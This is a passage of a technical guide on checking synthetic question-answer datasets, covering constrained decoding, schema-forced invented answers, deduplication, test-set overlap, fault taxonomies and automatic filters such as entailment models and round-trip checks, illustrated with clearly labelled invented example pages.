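A better prompt can prevent some format errors. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) reports that unreadable outputs from Llama 3 fell from 16% to 2% when the prompt asked for valid JSON only and showed example answers in code fences. The parser must be able to handle code fences in the output.

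### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops the model from producing a malformed output at all. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A program works out which tokens could come next in a valid record, given the schema and the text so far.
3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
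4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and chooses the next token from them.

Suppose the model has written the question about the lighthouse's height and the label `"answer":`. It gives a probability of 0.7 to a quotation mark coming next, 0.2 to the number 31 and 0.1 to `null`. The schema requires text, which must start with a quotation mark, so the program removes the other two options and the quotation mark's probability becomes 0.7 / 0.7 = 1.

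Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule like this. If *P*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the model's probability for token *s*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, the new probability is

*P*<sub>C</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) = *P*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) / *Z*<sub>t</sub> if the schema allows the token, and 0 if it doesn't,

where *Z*<sub>t</sub> is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a program can work out the allowed tokens for every situation once per schema, so looking them up adds almost no time.

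Constrained decoding works well on structure. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) reports an experiment with descriptions of car software in which 45 of 60 outputs had the right structure when the schema was only in the prompt, and all 60 did with constrained decoding. But it can't complete a record if the model runs out of tokens, and commercial services may enforce a schema less reliably. When Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three models reading 115 meeting transcripts, valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

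Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding left reasoning as good or better when the prompt and output format stayed the same. Several earlier studies had found that it made reasoning worse, which they attribute mostly to unfair comparisons in which the constrained model also had a different prompt. The format itself can still affect reasoning. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, four of six models did worse when they reasoned inside a JSON field than when they reasoned in ordinary text and a second model extracted the answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema is a particular burden for models below 3 billion parameters, which some builders use as generators.

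Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the constraint shouldn't make the correct answer less likely. With the reasoning held fixed, the constraint changes that answer's probability from *P*(*Y*\*) to *P*(*Y*\*) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z*<sub>T</sub>), and no *Z* is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer. That assumption fails when the right response is "not stated" and the schema has no place for it.

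### When a schema forces an answer

Suppose a builder wants years as whole numbers and the question is "In what year did the Skerrin Lighthouse get electric light?" The page doesn't give the year. The model might put 90% of its probability on `null`, but the schema forbids `null`, so the program removes that option and the model has to write a number. It may well write 1986, the year of the automatic lamp, which produces a valid record containing an invented fact.

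Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured this effect in 13 models. The models saw social media posts with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was therefore an invention. Here is how often five of the models invented one:

| Model | In prose | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form with required fields |
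|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Opus did well on the form with required fields mostly because it refused to fill it in. A pipeline would count those refusals as malformed outputs and retry them, which could lead the model to invent something. It is worth reading some of the failed outputs before retrying them all.

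The option to report insufficient evidence worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but all nine open-weight models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) still invented reactions at least 60% of the time. Usman also ran five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding and the option available. In 40 trials each, none of them used the option for the fields that described the reaction. Many builders use generators of this size, so adding "not stated" to a schema may not solve the problem for them.

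These percentages don't predict the error rate on ordinary pages, because Usman chose inputs that never contained the answer. In a second test, on customer support calls, four commercial models filled in every field correctly when they had the transcript. Without the transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A free-text answer field is therefore safer than a number or a fixed list, as long as a later check looks for such phrases.

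OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, makes every field in a schema mandatory but lets developers allow null as a value. It also warns that the model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. The model fills in fields in the order the schema lists them, so a developer could put a yes-or-no field called `answerable` between the question and the answer. A test on a few hundred pages could show whether this reduces invented answers.

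A record that follows the schema can easily contain wrong values, even when the answer is in the text. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time, but fewer than half of its records had every value right. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right. Some of these errors are only differences in wording, because the scoring would count "United States" as wrong where the stored answer was "American".

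### The X-Coder audit

A mechanical fault can account for most of the errors in a dataset. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write programming tasks, along with solutions and tests. A test resembles a question-answer pair from a web page because it has an input and the output that a correct program should give. To find that output, the team ran several model-written programs on each input and took the most common result.

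People then checked 150 randomly chosen tasks and found wrong test labels in 12.7% of them. In 94% of the wrong labels, the expected output was empty. This happened in tasks that asked for a function without specifying how the program should read its input and print its output. A program that only defines a function prints nothing, so if most of the programs did that, the vote would have made an empty output the official answer.

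Before building the final training set, Wu and colleagues added a rule that rejects this pattern. If the sample was typical, the rule would cut the share of wrong labels from 12.7% to roughly 1%. Checking for blank outputs at the start would have had the same effect.

Generated question-answer pairs can have the same kind of fault. An error rate of 13% might mean thousands of unrelated mistakes or one mistake repeated thousands of times, and the second is far easier to fix. Builders should sort the errors in a sample by cause before they pay for a better generator. The audit also gives a reason for caution about using agreement between models as a check, since agreement can't catch a mistake that all the models make.

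### Duplicates and overlap with test sets

Duplicates appear when a crawl contains several copies of a page, or when the model generates the same question twice. A program can find exact copies by converting the text to lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and comparing the results. It should compare the question and answer together, because a question like "How long did keepers live in the tower?" could come from pages about two different lighthouses. A program that compared only questions would throw away one of the answers at random. Flagging both pairs as too vague would be better.

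Near-duplicates are harder. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two questions share divided by the number of different words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

"How tall is the Skerrin Lighthouse?" and "What is the height of the Skerrin Lighthouse?" ask the same thing but share only four of their nine distinct words, a score of 0.44. "In what month do the Skerrin stairs open?" and "In what month do the Skerrin stairs close?" share seven of nine, a score of 0.78, but their answers are May and September. Any cut-off low enough to catch the duplicate also deletes a good question-answer pair. Comparing the answers as well would keep both questions about the stairs.

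A model that has trained on test questions will score too well on them, so Wu and colleagues checked their tasks for overlap with LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They took every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each benchmark problem and measured what share of those runs appeared in each training task. The highest share was 6.9%. They also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to look for similar problems worded differently.

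Checking for shared runs of 13 tokens suits programming problems, which are often hundreds of tokens long, but many factual questions are shorter than 13 tokens. The question about the lighthouse's height would pass this check even if the training data had an exact copy. Short questions need exact matching, shorter runs or embeddings. If the records include their source pages, a builder can also leave out every page the test set draws on.

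### The checks in order

A builder should start with the checks that take the least effort and count the rejections at each step by generator, prompt and website, because a sudden rise in one group often means a systematic fault.

1. Check whether the model finished or ran out of tokens. This misses outputs that ended normally but left out some of the pairs.
2. Remove code fences and introductions, then parse the output. This can't tell whether the parser put the text in the right fields.
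3. Validate the fields, data types and lengths against the schema. Yehudai and colleagues also used format and length rules. A wrong date in the right format will pass.
4. Search for blanks and placeholders, including answers that contain only spaces. This misses a default value that looks real, and it can reject "None" when that is the correct answer.
5. Search for common refusal phrases. This misses unusual wording and may catch a genuine quotation of someone apologising.
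6. Look for extra "Question:" and "Answer:" labels inside a field. Wu and colleagues similarly reject solutions with more than one block of code after the reasoning. Two answers that run together without labels will get through.
7. List the most frequent answers and the most frequent openings, and read the top hundred of each. This reveals repeated faults, but not an invented fact that is different in every record.
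8. Remove exact duplicates, then review near-duplicates. Word matching misses paraphrases, and neither step can tell which of two conflicting answers is right.
9. Remove pairs that overlap with any test set the model will face. This can't detect test questions that the generator learned in its own training and reproduced in different words, or overlap with a test that nobody has published yet.

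## Invented facts, wrong answers and faulty questions

A record can pass every format check and still contain a false answer or a useless question. Finding these faults requires reading the question and answer and comparing them with the source page. The examples below come from a second invented page.

> **The Varn Island ferry.** Ruth Ansell founded the ferry in 1921, and her brother Tom built its first boat, the *Petrel*, which carried 40 passengers. Today the crossing takes 25 minutes. The ferry makes six return trips a day from May to September and two a day in other months. Children under five travel free with a paying adult.

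Suppose that the *Petrel* really carried 14 passengers, and that whoever wrote the page misheard "fourteen" as "forty".

### Faults in the answer

| Fault | Question | Stored answer | Answer the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | What was the Varn Island ferry's first boat? | The *Petrel*, a wooden steamboat | The *Petrel* |
| Swapped name | Who built the *Petrel*? | Ruth Ansell | Tom Ansell |
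| Wrong calculation | How many crossings does the Varn Island ferry make on a day in July? | 6 | 12 |
| Omitted condition | Do children travel free on the Varn Island ferry? | Yes | Only under-fives with a paying adult |
| Error copied from the page | How many passengers did the *Petrel* carry? | 40 | 40, though the truth is 14 |

A generator draws on the page in its prompt and on patterns it learned in pretraining, and its output doesn't show which of the two a word came from. Many ferries in the 1920s were wooden steamboats, so "wooden steamboat" is likely to follow "The *Petrel*, a", even though the page doesn't mention wood or steam. The detail may well be true. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, sort hallucinations into 11 types and call this one "baseless information". They count it as an error only when the task requires strict adherence to a given text. Before counting errors,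 builders therefore need to decide whether true additions are acceptable, because two people applying different rules to the same sample could report very different error rates.

The swapped name is harder to spot because both names are in the same sentence on the page. A program that only checked whether the answer's words occur on the page would miss the error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mix-up. Scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. In one answer comparing three papers, the model, Mixtral 8x7B, repeatedly matched a paper's year with another paper's content.

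The wrong number of crossings comes from counting a return trip as one crossing. Models also make mistakes when they give a result without working it out. *DataGen* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write new questions in the style of four existing benchmarks, giving it example questions but no source pages. Only 44% of its answers to school math problems were right at first. Accuracy rose to about 90% after a program recalculated the answers and replaced those that didn't match its results (the paper gives both 88% and 92%). Current models are much better at arithmetic than GPT-4 was in 2024, but many builders use small generators and ask for an answer with no working.

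Conditions are easy to lose because generators often write short answers, and a condition may be at the end of a sentence or in a different one. A missing detail isn't always a fault. A useful test is whether someone who relied on the answer would go wrong, as the parents of a seven-year-old would here. Martin-Boyle and colleagues discuss an answer that correctly lists four measurements of a microphone's performance but omits the sound frequency, equipment and test conditions. The experts considered it misleading because the results depend on those details.

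An answer that copies an error from its source page is faithful but incorrect, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, ran automated fact-checking on a sample of 10,000 real web documents and found factual errors in 1.8%. The share across the whole web is probably higher, because the sample came from a collection of high-quality pages and the software could only find errors it was able to verify.

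Builders could try to remove such pages first. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash counted the false claims, reasoning steps and reasoning errors in web pages, and an AI agent used the counts to design rules for choosing pretraining data. The best rule led to a score of 0.9502 in predicting unseen text (lower is better), compared with 0.9518 for random selection. But a rule based only on page length and variety of wording led to 0.9504, so the counts added very little. The result might be different for a test set, where false pages matter more.

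### Why figures and names go wrong so often

A model that adds an unsupported detail is guessing, and a general detail is more likely to be right than a specific one. If nine in ten ferries of the period had wooden hulls, "wooden" has a 90% chance of being right. The *Petrel*'s first engineer could have had any of thousands of names, so an invented name is almost certainly wrong, even though it looks as natural in a sentence as "wooden" does.

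A model can learn the form of a specific detail much more easily than its content. Citations nearly always have authors, a year and a title, so a model can produce a convincing one even if it has learned nothing about the paper. In the answers that Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied, the model cited table 19 of a paper with four tables and page 13 of a ten-page article. It also got authors, journals and document identifiers wrong in references to real papers.

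People often overlook these inventions. When ten scientists read freely, only one noticed invented citation details. With a checklist that asked about them, eight found some, according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. Anyone who reads a sample should have a list of specific things to check, including names, dates, figures and references.

A model can freely add figures when nothing requires it to follow its source, as in a document that Yang generated from a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego. The document says the city has just under 100 coffee shops and that almost half of them are on one avenue, but neither figure is in the printed part of the post. It also calls the baristas at Café Lestat amazing, though the post calls them average.

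Many wrong figures are distortions of a figure that the source does contain. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classifies 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed in answers based on heart-disease guidelines:

| Type of error | Share of the 59 |
|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 42.4% |
| Strength or logic of a recommendation | 23.7% |
| Official class or level of a recommendation | 13.6% |
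| Fabricated attribution | 10.2% |

Invented attributions were rare here but common in the answers about scientific papers. One likely reason is that Martin-Boyle and colleagues' prompt asked for a citation for every claim, which gave the model many chances to invent one. A builder who stores the source page in each record can add the reference with an ordinary program instead of asking the model for it.

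The cardiology figures cover only errors that automatic checking had flagged, so types of error the checker tends to miss will be underrepresented. The experts attributed 26 other flagged cases to differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. An answer can therefore also be unfaithful to its page but correct because it matches a later edition.

### Faults in the question

| Fault | Question | Stored answer | Problem |
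|---|---|---|---|
| Makes sense only beside the passage | How long does the author say the crossing takes? | 25 minutes | It names neither the author nor the crossing |
| Several right answers | How many return trips a day does the Varn Island ferry make? | Six | It makes two in winter |
| No answer on the page | How much is an adult ticket for the Varn Island ferry? | £5 | The page gives no price |
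| False premise | Why did Tom Ansell found the Varn Island ferry? | To carry the island's mail | Ruth founded it, and the page gives no reason |
| Gives its answer away | What was the name of the *Petrel*, the Varn Island ferry's first boat? | The *Petrel* | The answer is in the question |
| Answer to a different question | How long does the crossing to Varn Island take? | The ferry makes six return trips a day in summer | The answer is true but doesn't help |

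The first two faults have the same cause. A generator writes questions with the passage in its input. If the passage mentions only one author, one crossing and one ferry timetable, a question about "the author" can be clear alongside the passage but unclear to anyone who can't see it. The best check is to read the question alone before looking at the passage.

The usual repair for a question with several right answers is to add the missing time, place or name, for example "on a day in July". *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark that tests models with misleading passages, stores a "scope" with each question to specify which case it concerns. Reviewers then check that the passage supports the answer for that scope.

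People write ambiguous questions too. For *ListQA* (2026), 44 people wrote questions about Wikipedia tables, and a second person checked each one. A later audit of 481 questions found faults in eight, mostly ambiguous wording rather than false facts.

Questions that the page doesn't answer often come from prompts that demand a fixed number of questions. A model can also fail to find an answer that is there. In one case that Martin-Boyle and colleagues report, the model's answer was that a paper gave no specific results, although they were in a table on page 8. Before deleting many pairs as unanswerable, a builder should check whether the program that extracted the text lost the tables.

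A false premise in a question can make a reasonable-looking answer wrong. One scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", although the system works only in a crash. The model lacked the background knowledge to detect the conflict. A generator can create the same problem by mixing up two names in a question and then answering as if the premise were true.

A model is especially likely to write a question that gives away its answer when it starts from the answer, because the answer's words are in the prompt and can easily end up in the question. A program can search each question for its stored answer, but it should only flag the matches, since a question that offers a choice, such as "Did Ruth or Tom Ansell build the *Petrel*?", has to include the answer.

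An answer to a different question can be hard to notice because everything in it may be true. For example, one scientist asked how diffractive optics (components that bend light using fine patterns) are made and got an answer about their properties and uses. Still, nine of the ten scientists noticed some kind of misread question without a checklist, so readers who know the subject seem fairly good at catching misreadings in general.

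### What the DataGen reviewers found

Huang and colleagues had five students review four sets of questions that *DataGen* produced, each containing between 193 and 226 questions in the style of a different benchmark. GSM8K consists of school math problems, HellaSwag asks what happens next in a situation, MMLU covers academic subjects and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table gives the share of each type of fault in the generated questions.

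| Type of fault | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact or answer | 41% | 14% | 69% | 79% |
| Wrong format | 20% | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Several right answers | 0% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Unclear or otherwise faulty question | 39% | 14% | 23% | 21% |

These percentages, including the 79% for TruthfulQA, are shares of the faults found, not of all the questions. Huang and colleagues don't give the number of faults behind each column. The HellaSwag percentages exactly match seven faults split into one, two, three and one. If there were only seven, one more ambiguous question would have changed those percentages noticeably.

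The pattern still makes sense. Wrong facts are the most common fault when a question has one correct answer that the model has to supply from its training, while a question about what happens next can easily have two plausible endings. Builders should expect different faults from different kinds of question and count them separately.

The reviewers may also have missed some errors. They recorded no MMLU-style question with several right answers, but one published example asks which statement about viral uncoating (the removal of a virus's shell inside a cell) is accurate. The answer key marks only one option as correct, though at least two others also appear to be true, including the statement that uncoating can occur in various parts of the cell.

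A popular error can enter the data even when the model is given no source page. GPT-4 wrote a question about the original meaning of "blood is thicker than water" and gave as the correct answer that the saying once meant the opposite of what it means today. This story is common online, but there is little historical evidence for it. A later step compared the question with Wikipedia and changed the answer key. If a builder had generated the question from a web page that repeats the story, the wrong answer would have been faithful to that page.

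### How common the errors are

Few published studies count errors in question-answer pairs written from ordinary web pages. The closest so far is the audit by Yue and colleagues, who found invented content in 10% of 50 rewritten pairs. Audits of other kinds of text give some idea of the range of error rates. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examines responses to questions that real users typed. The table also includes the audits of *ListQA* and *MisleadQA* and two audits by Yang.

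| Text checked | Sample | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 10,000 documents, checked by software | 1.8% |
| Synthetic documents from three versions of a generator | 10,000 documents, checked by software | 15.1%, 8.7% and 6.5% |
| Factual sentences that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about a given text | About 70 sentences, checked by researchers | 5.6% |
| Responses in real chats | 800 responses, checked by people | 31.4% |
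| Human-written questions about Wikipedia tables | 481 questions, checked by people | 1.7% |
| Questions with supporting passages in a finished benchmark | 150 questions, checked by people | 0.7% |

The GPT-4 Turbo sentences are probably the most useful comparison for someone generating pairs, because the model was given the source text. It was asked to discuss the people, things and ideas in articles and stories, and the relationships between them. The researchers sampled 150 sentences, set aside about half because they expressed opinions or interpretations, and checked whether the source supported the rest. With so few sentences left, the unsupported share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. Yang warns that the texts were fairly easy for the model and that it might invent more when writing about something like a research paper.

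The low error rates for the two question sets were measured after both sets had been checked. In *ListQA*, reviewers had discarded about 10% of the pairs before the audit, so comparing its 1.7% error rate with that of unfiltered model output would exaggerate the advantage of human writers.

The unit also matters a great deal. If a fraction *p* of sentences contain an error and the errors are independent, the share of documents of *n* sentences with at least one error is

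1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of sentences contained errors, about 18% of 20-sentence documents would contain at least one. A document error rate of 15% could therefore reflect a very low error rate per sentence, and a short question-answer pair has far fewer sentences that could be wrong than a long document does.

But errors often cluster. The chat study looked at two responses from each of 400 conversations and found errors in 31.4% of responses. If errors were independent, 53% of conversations would have at least one faulty response. Only 41% did, because a conversation with one faulty response was more likely to have another. Errors could cluster in the same way among question-answer pairs from one difficult page, so a sample should include many different pages.

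Even a careful count of errors will usually be too low. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) began with 1,627 errors that people had found in texts meant to match a source. The researchers then used a model to flag possible errors that people had missed, and human annotators reviewed them. This raised the total by 31%, to 2,131.

### Training on documents with errors

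The synthetic documents in the table came from a method that gives the generator no written instructions:

1. A program finds pairs of related documents in a collection of web text.
2. A model with pretraining only learns to write one document of each pair when given the other.
3. The model receives real documents and writes new, related ones.
4. A fresh model trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

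The generator learned to write a related document, which naturally includes material that isn't in the original. A model told to answer only from the page has a much narrower task, so a builder can't use these rates to predict the rates for question-answer pairs.

Yang ran the method at three scales and compared it with training repeatedly on the same real documents, for the same total number of tokens. A third set of models had access to a much larger supply of real documents. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering benchmarks.

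| | 3-billion-parameter model, 200 billion tokens | 3-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens | 6-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% |
| Accuracy with repeated real documents | 47.66% | 55.35% | 58.29% |
| Gain from adding synthetic documents | 2.32 points | 0.84 points | 1.32 points |
| Gain from many more real documents | 5.54 points | 1.73 points | 2.26 points |

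The synthetic documents helped at every scale, even when about one in seven contained a factual error. They produced roughly 40% to 60% of the gain that a much larger supply of real text produced. In the smallest experiment, they made up 37.5% of the training tokens, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 22.51% to 25.87%.

This is good evidence that a dataset with many errors can still be worth training on when the alternative is repeating the same pages. It doesn't show whether the errors did harm, because Yang didn't train a model on corrected versions of the same documents. Comparing the columns doesn't show this either, because the amount of real text, the model size and the share of synthetic text also changed between experiments.

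### Two taxonomies and what they offer for repairs

A taxonomy of faults is most useful to a builder when different labels lead to different repairs. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines ten faults in generated questions, in three groups. The structural faults are incomplete questions and statements that aren't questions. The linguistic faults are spelling errors, grammar errors, vagueness and needless copying from the passage. The third group covers questions that are off topic, contradict the passage, ask for information it doesn't contain or don't match the stored answer.

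Martin-Boyle and colleagues instead classify faults in answers. Their schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories, which came from experts' comments on 68 question-answer pairs and from interviews with ten more scientists. The categories are incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and system failures. Here is roughly how the two taxonomies would label some of the ferry examples:

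| Fault | Question taxonomy | Answer taxonomy | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | No label | Hallucination | Delete the detail |
| Swapped name | No label | Basic accuracy issue | Copy the right name from the page |
| Omitted condition | No label | Lacking details | Add the condition |
| Error copied from the page | No label | No label | Check another source |
| Several right answers | Vague | No label | Add the month |
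| No answer on the page | Information not mentioned | No label | Drop the pair |
| False premise | Factual error | No label | Correct the question, then check the answer |
| Answer to a different question | Off-target answer | Question redirection | Rewrite either half |

Neither taxonomy is enough by itself, and neither covers errors copied from the page, because both treat the source as correct. They also differ in whether they count the question or the answer as the error when the two don't match. Fu and colleagues judge the question written for a given answer, while Martin-Boyle and colleagues judge the answer to a scientist's question. A builder can change either one, and if the stored answer is true and useful, writing a new question for it may be easier.

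Incorrect and incomplete answers call for different remedies. For incorrect answers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend checking figures, equations and citations. For incomplete ones, they recommend better prompts or better extraction of tables. An answer can be both incorrect and incomplete. For example, "Children under six travel free" gives the wrong age and doesn't mention the paying adult, so correcting only the age would still leave the answer misleading.

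Claims that contradict the page and claims that the page doesn't mention need different fixes. The builder can correct a contradiction by copying the right value from the page, but has to delete an unmentioned claim or look elsewhere. Xu and colleagues make this distinction for answers, and Fu and colleagues make it for questions.

Dividing factual errors into finer types may not be worth the effort. Xu and colleagues distinguish facts that a model recalls wrongly from facts that it combines or interprets wrongly, but someone building a dataset would correct both by looking up the fact. Their detection model also performed poorly on these two types, scoring 35.9 and 26.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. It classified many of the errors it missed as correct answers.

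Even the simpler question labels are hard for a general-purpose model to apply. When Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label faulty and sound questions, it chose exactly the right set of labels for 38.6% of them. A small classifier trained for the job did so for 75.7%. But accurate labels can help a model judge quality. In a trial with 300 questions, telling judge models which errors people had found improved the match between the models' scores and human scores by 56.6% on average.

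One error can also cause others, and the builder should then fix the earliest one first. In one case, a scientist asked about "BVI noise", the helicopter noise caused by blade-vortex interaction. The model expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" and then described the wrong kind of sound source. The whole answer needed rewriting, because correcting only the abbreviation would have left the false explanation in place.

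## Automatic filters for support and correctness

Builders use other models to find answers that the source page doesn't support and questions that don't make sense, because a schema check can't detect these faults and people can't read ten million pairs. An automatic filter checks each pair, usually together with its source page, and keeps or discards it. Builders need to know how often the filter keeps a faulty pair and how often it discards a good one.

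### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator writes 100,000 pairs and 20% of them are faulty. A filter removes 80% of the faulty pairs and 10% of the good ones. The builder then adds a second filter of the same strength.

| | Good pairs | Faulty pairs | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20% |
| After one filter | 72,000 | 4,000 | 76,000 | 5.3% |
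| After a second, independent filter | 64,800 | 800 | 65,600 | 1.2% |
| After a second filter with identical mistakes | 72,000 | 4,000 | 76,000 | 5.3% |

The share of pairs that survive is the yield, and the share of survivors that are faulty is the residual error rate. If *p* is the share of faulty pairs at the start, *φ* the share of good pairs that the filter keeps and *ψ* the share of faulty pairs that it keeps, then

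yield = (1 − *p*)*φ* + *pψ*

residual error rate = *pψ* / yield.

The share of faulty pairs that remain after filtering depends on the generator as well as the filter. If half of the generated pairs are faulty, the same filter reduces that share to 18%. If only 5% are faulty, it reduces the share to 1.2%, but it discards 9,500 good pairs to remove 4,000 bad ones. After switching to a better generator, a builder should check whether the old filter is still worth running.

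*VisionFoundry* (2026), a project that generates images for training vision models, measured these rates by checking 140 candidates by hand. Its filter kept 99 good images and 1 faulty one, and rejected 30 faulty images and 10 good ones. This reduced the share of faulty images from 22% to 1% but discarded 9% of the good ones. With only one error among 100 kept images, the true error rate could easily be a few times higher. Many projects check only what their filter kept, so they can't tell how much good material they lost.

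### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To use one as a filter:

1. A program combines the question and answer into a statement, such as "The Skerrin Lighthouse is 31 metres tall."
2. The model receives the source passage and the statement.
3. It outputs a probability that the passage implies the statement.
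4. The program keeps the pair if the probability is above a threshold.

This automates the "According to the page" test, so it passes the lighthouse's false opening date and rejects the true one. The model also receives a statement instead of the question, so it can miss faults in the question. For example, "Keepers of the Skerrin Lighthouse lived in the tower for 112 years" follows from the page, but the question may have been "How long did keepers live in the tower?", which doesn't name the lighthouse.

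Filters can also miss errors in long answers, because a single score for the whole answer may exceed the threshold even when one claim is unsupported. For example, "31 metres, with granite walls" contains one supported claim and one unsupported one. Scoring each claim separately and keeping the lowest score is stricter, but it takes more computation and makes the filter more likely to reject a good answer.

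Specialist language may cause less trouble than expected. *CasualSynth* (2026), a method for generating synthetic records, tested its entailment model on 200 passages of heavy clinical jargon, and the model was right 94.6% of the time. The accuracy of the accepted data stayed between 98.5% and 99.1% when the threshold was varied from 0.80 to 0.90. The paper recommends a short human audit to find subjects where the model is right less than 90% of the time.

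*CasualSynth* also has the generator try again when the filter rejects a sample, up to five or ten times. Easy samples passed early and difficult ones used up all their attempts. Retrying can be dangerous when the page doesn't contain an answer. If the generator invents an answer every time and each has a 20% chance of passing the filter, 67% of such questions will have a false answer in the dataset after five attempts, and 89% after ten. Builders should allow few retries and store the number of attempts with each pair, so that they can separately check the pairs that took several attempts to pass.

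### Answering the question again

A round-trip check has a model answer the generated question and compares the result with the stored answer. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced it for generated question-answer pairs, with machine translation as their inspiration. They used three models, all trained on questions that people had written or searched for:

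1. One model picks a likely answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a passage about baseball.
2. Another writes a question for that answer: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
3. A third reads the passage and the question, without being told the answer, and gives its own.
4. If the two answers match, the program keeps the pair.

The team generated 8 million questions with each of two sets of models, and the check kept 2.4 million from one set and 3.2 million from the other. In a sample the team read, 39% of 46 kept pairs were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. Since the check kept 30% to 40% of all pairs, these figures imply that it raised the share of correct pairs from about 25% to 39% and discarded roughly 40% to 50% of the correct ones. Most of the pairs it kept were still wrong, but models trained on them did better than models trained on the same number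 of unfiltered pairs.

Current models read far better than those of 2019, but the check still has the same main weakness. If the model that wrote the question and the model that answers it misread a sentence in the same way, their answers match, so the check misses the error. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) used GPT-2 to write the questions and BERT, a different kind of model, to answer them. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* (2020) recommended a checker that is different from, and preferably stronger than, the model that will train on the pairs. By contrast, *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) had GPT-4 answer its own questions. This is convenient and should catch occasional slips, but a model is likely to repeat a misreading that comes from its training.

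The usual round-trip check also misses questions that make sense only beside the passage, because the checker has the passage too. *PAQ* (2021), a set of 65 million pairs from Wikipedia, solved this by making the checker find the answer in all of Wikipedia. "How long did keepers live in the tower?" would pass the usual check but almost certainly fail this one. *Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) credits the change with producing less ambiguous questions. According to *QA Is the New KR* (2022), the filter discarded more than three quarters of the questions, probably including some good ones whose answers the checker couldn't find.

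The way answers are compared can also cause errors. A program that requires identical text will reject "31 m" when the stored answer is "31 metres", while one that only requires shared words might accept "six return trips" as a match for "six crossings".

The builder can also check for **agreement among several answers**. One model answers the question five times with some randomness, or five models answer it once each, and the builder keeps the pair if at least four answers match the stored one. This catches guesses about names and figures well, because guesses tend to differ. It can't catch a mistake that most of the answers share, which is how blank outputs became official answers in the X-Coder dataset.

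If the models can see the page, their agreement shows that the answer is probably faithful to it. Without the page, they rely on what they learned in training, so their agreement can reveal errors on the page itself. If five models all answer 1847 and the stored answer is 1874, someone should look up the date. But on obscure subjects, such as a small island's ferry, the models will mostly guess, and a builder who discarded every disagreement would lose most of the page's new information.

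### Reward models and the Genie ratings

A reward model predicts which answers people will like. Developers train it on people's choices between two responses, so that it scores the chosen one higher. To use it as a filter, a program discards question-answer pairs that the model scores below a threshold. This helps find answers that ramble or address a different question. But people comparing two answers often don't check the facts, so a fluent, made-up answer can score well.

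Yehudai and colleagues combined three filters in Genie, their 2024 project that had Falcon-40B write pairs from Wikipedia:

1. A format filter removed outputs without the labels for the question or answer, outputs of fewer than ten words, and outputs more than 1.5 times as long as the passage.
2. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters removed answers that the passage didn't support.
3. A reward model removed pairs that scored below 0.5, a threshold the team chose by experiment.

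People then rated 100 random pairs from the unfiltered data and 100 from the filtered data.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| The question is relevant to the page | 67% | 92% |
| The question is clear | 63% | 67% |
| The answer addresses the question | 80% | 98% |
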